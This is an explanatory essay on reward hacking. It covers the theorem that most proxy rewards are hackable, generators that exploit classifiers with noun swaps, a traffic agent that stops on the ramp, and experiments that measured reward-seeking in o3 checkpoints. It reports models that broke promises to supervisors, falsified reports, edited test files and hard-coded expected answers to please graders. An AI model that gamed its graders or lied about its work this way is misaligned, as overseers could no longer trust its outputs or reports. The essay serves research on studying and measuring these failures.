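Suppose two rewriters must make the sentence about beef bolognese negative. The first replaces "wonderfully" with "terribly" half the time and copies the source unchanged the other half. The second always replaces "oven" with "game". In the earlier worked example, the classifier gave the negative label a probability of 5% for the source, 87% for the "game" edit and 95% for the "terribly" edit. Suppose also that the true reward is 1 for the "terribly" edit and 0 for anything else.

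| Rewriter | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, but succeeds half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always swaps the noun | 0.87 | 0 |

Moving from the honest rewriter to the swapping one raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. This happens because the classifier scores the swap far too high compared with a failed attempt, even though it scores the honest edit highest of the three sentences.

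Skalse and colleagues prove that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. Their theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. The set of policies must contain an open set, which roughly means that it includes a policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly in any direction without the policy leaving the set. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same return, they must rank the policies identically. A proxy that distinguishes between policies but ranks them differently from the true reward is therefore always hackable.

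This is because, for texts of limited length, the expected return is the sum of each possible text's probability times its reward, so it is linear in the probabilities. If two linear functions do not rank all points identically, some direction raises one and lowers the other. From any point in an open set, there is room for a small step in that direction.

The set of all policies, including those that choose at random, meets the condition because it contains an open set. The set of policies with nearly the highest proxy reward also contains one, so considering only those policies doesn't avoid the problem. Limiting KL divergence doesn't avoid it either if the reference model gives every possible text a nonzero probability.

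### Why the theorem does not doom every proxy

The theorem proves that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will make it. In the example above, a generator that reached the highest proxy reward would always write the honest edit, because 95% is more than 87%, so full optimization would give the right result even though the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

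The definition is also very strict, since it counts any disagreement between the two rewards, even a small or harmless one. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would get a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but nobody needs to worry that training will find this policy.

The result does not extend to finite sets of policies. For any reward function and any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, Skalse and colleagues prove that some unhackable proxy ranks the policies differently than the reward function does, but still distinguishes between some of them. In one example, a robot can clean or skip each of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic alone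 than for cleaning both other rooms.

Choosing between finished rewriters also means choosing from a finite set. If the honest rewriter above succeeded more than about 91% of the time, the classifier would score it higher than the swapping one, and a reader would prefer it too. A proxy can therefore be good enough to choose between two finished systems and still be exploitable when used to train one.

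A real generator's policies may not contain an open set, because a neural network has far fewer parameters than there are texts and so cannot produce every possible combination of probabilities over them. The theorem may therefore not apply to real generators, but that is no reason to trust a particular classifier. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend testing the resulting policy before deploying it.

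*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition that is closer to what designers worry about. The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

Pang and colleagues' first Sudoku generator probably meets this definition, since it produced far fewer valid grids than imitation alone did. On the Amazon data, nobody rated the generator's rewrites before and after the stage in which it learned the swaps, so the published figures aren't enough to tell whether it meets the definition.

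Safe proxies are possible under the looser definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, optimizing its repaired reward yields a policy with at least as much true reward as the reference policy.

### Do more capable systems exploit more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how an agent's capability affects specification gaming. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks (controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid) and trained neural networks of very different sizes on them. For five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks got larger, and for four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size.

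In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. The average speed rose, but so did the average commute time, because the car on the ramp was stuck.

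Most of these proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, so a positive correlation did not guarantee safety. Greater capability was not always harmful. In Riverraid, where the true reward was the game score, larger networks steered better and also scored more points when the proxy reward favored staying alive and shooting little.

The text studies do not show whether larger generators exploit classifiers more. None of the style-transfer experiments described above used human judges to compare generators of different sizes trained against the same classifier. Comparing sizes across studies doesn't help, because the rewards and tasks differ too.

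The Sudoku experiments show that a generator needs very little capability to learn an exploit. The generator that learned to end its grids in 7 had only two encoder and two decoder layers and represented each token with 32 numbers. GPT-2, which made the noun swaps, is also small by current standards.

Pan and colleagues treat longer training as another form of capability. The evidence from text generators is closer to theirs on this point, since the true score can rise and then fall as optimization continues.

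Size may not have the same effect in style transfer as in the traffic task. Only the larger networks found the strategy of stopping a car on the ramp, but replacing a noun is easier than the intended edit, which requires finding the words that express an opinion and choosing good opposites for them. A larger generator might be better at the intended edit and so make it more often. It might also find subtler exploits that readers would miss.

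### Adversarial examples

A sentence that a classifier mislabels after a small edit looks much like an adversarial example. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue et al., 2024) defines adversarial examples as correctly classified inputs that someone deliberately changes so that the classifier mislabels them. The changed text must usually stay grammatical and keep its meaning and true label.

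Roth and colleagues reward a rewriter for misleading a classifier, so their training resembles style transfer. But a style-transfer system has to change the text's true label along with the classifier's verdict, whereas they want adversarial examples, which fool the classifier only if the true label stays the same.

The bolognese sentence "in the game" fails as style transfer because it is still positive. It also fails as an adversarial example, which should preserve the meaning, because the edit changed where the cooking happened. This is typical of content-word swaps, which usually change unrelated content but not the true label. The endless one-star reviews were different because they really were negative.

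Intent does not always separate the two. *A4NT*, the system that disguised bloggers' ages, was meant to mislead classifiers while preserving the meaning, but changing "wife" to "crush" misled the classifier and altered the meaning.

An attacker can look for a different classifier mistake to exploit in each text, but training a generator favors mistakes that work across many texts, because updates from different sentences then reinforce the same behavior. This may be why a common noun like "game" was so useful. OpenAI warned in 2016 that adversarial examples for a neural network that supplies the reward could create high-reward regions unrelated to any reasonable goal.

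### Does the generator need to know about its judge?

A rewriter trained with gradients doesn't need a representation of the classifier, because the classifier affects it only through changes to its parameters. If designers replaced the classifier after training, the rewriter would keep writing "game" until further training changed those parameters.

A large language model may have learned what a grader is and how developers train models like itself, so it could act on what it predicts the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that acts to help its user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

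The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that put the two in conflict. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat a false claim as fact. For example, one copy of a model learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

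R(grader prefers single, users double) − R(grader prefers double, users single)

where R is the share of programs in which the model uses mostly single quotation marks. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the users.

Both beliefs are necessary because when early experiments described only one party's preference, models sometimes inferred that the others shared it. The researchers also avoided stating the beliefs in the prompt, because a model might suspect it was being tested. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how an AI model behaved, so the models could not copy an example.

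Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four saved versions (checkpoints) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They tested three coding-style choices on 14 sets of programming tasks, pairing the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. On average, later checkpoints followed the grader more in all three pairings. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

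Another experiment tested honesty. The model could complete a programming task only by promising a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise after learning what the grader and OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
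|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

So the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

The method also detected a difference in Redwood Research's models. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to 86 points for the version that had learned to edit test files. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

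The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family. The researchers fine-tuned each version once per pair of beliefs. When they repeated one fine-tuning five times on a smaller model, the results differed by at most 6 points, but the five document collections overlapped heavily. They also trained three models to please a known party, and the method usually identified the right party. But the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers suspect that its training had not worked well.

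### One phenomenon or several?

Krakovna and colleagues' definition puts the boat, the noun swaps and errors in other learned rewards in one category. Skalse and colleagues' definition also doesn't depend on what happens inside the system, because it compares only policies and their returns. On this view, what matters is that optimization found a gap between the proxy and the true objective, whether or not the system knew about the gap.

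For Højmark and colleagues, whether a system is reward-seeking depends on its beliefs. They say the boat was not reward-seeking, because it was not aware of its situation, and the same reasoning would rule out the noun-swapping generator. In a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they add that reward hacking and reward-seeking do not imply each other. A model can learn a narrow trick without thinking about rewards, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as good behavior is rewarded.

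Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also treats motivation as central. It describes how current AI systems write expected test answers into their code or play down problems to score well, and argues that this behavior increasingly seems to come from a motivation to do well in training and evaluation.

The broad view is enough to explain why the exploits occur, since a gap in the reward can produce them whether or not the generator has any beliefs. The distinction matters more for predicting the effect of a correction. If the classifier is corrected so that it no longer links "game" with complaints, retraining the generator removes the reason for that swap. But correcting a reward-seeker's grader may only teach the model what the grader now rewards, and leave its tendency to follow graders intact.

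Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two is not sharp, because a model can be aware of its situation to different degrees. Today's rewriters are often large language models, which might fall on either side. The experiments on o3 tested coding style and honesty, not the rewriting of texts, so they do not show whether a model trained on a style score would act on beliefs about its judge.
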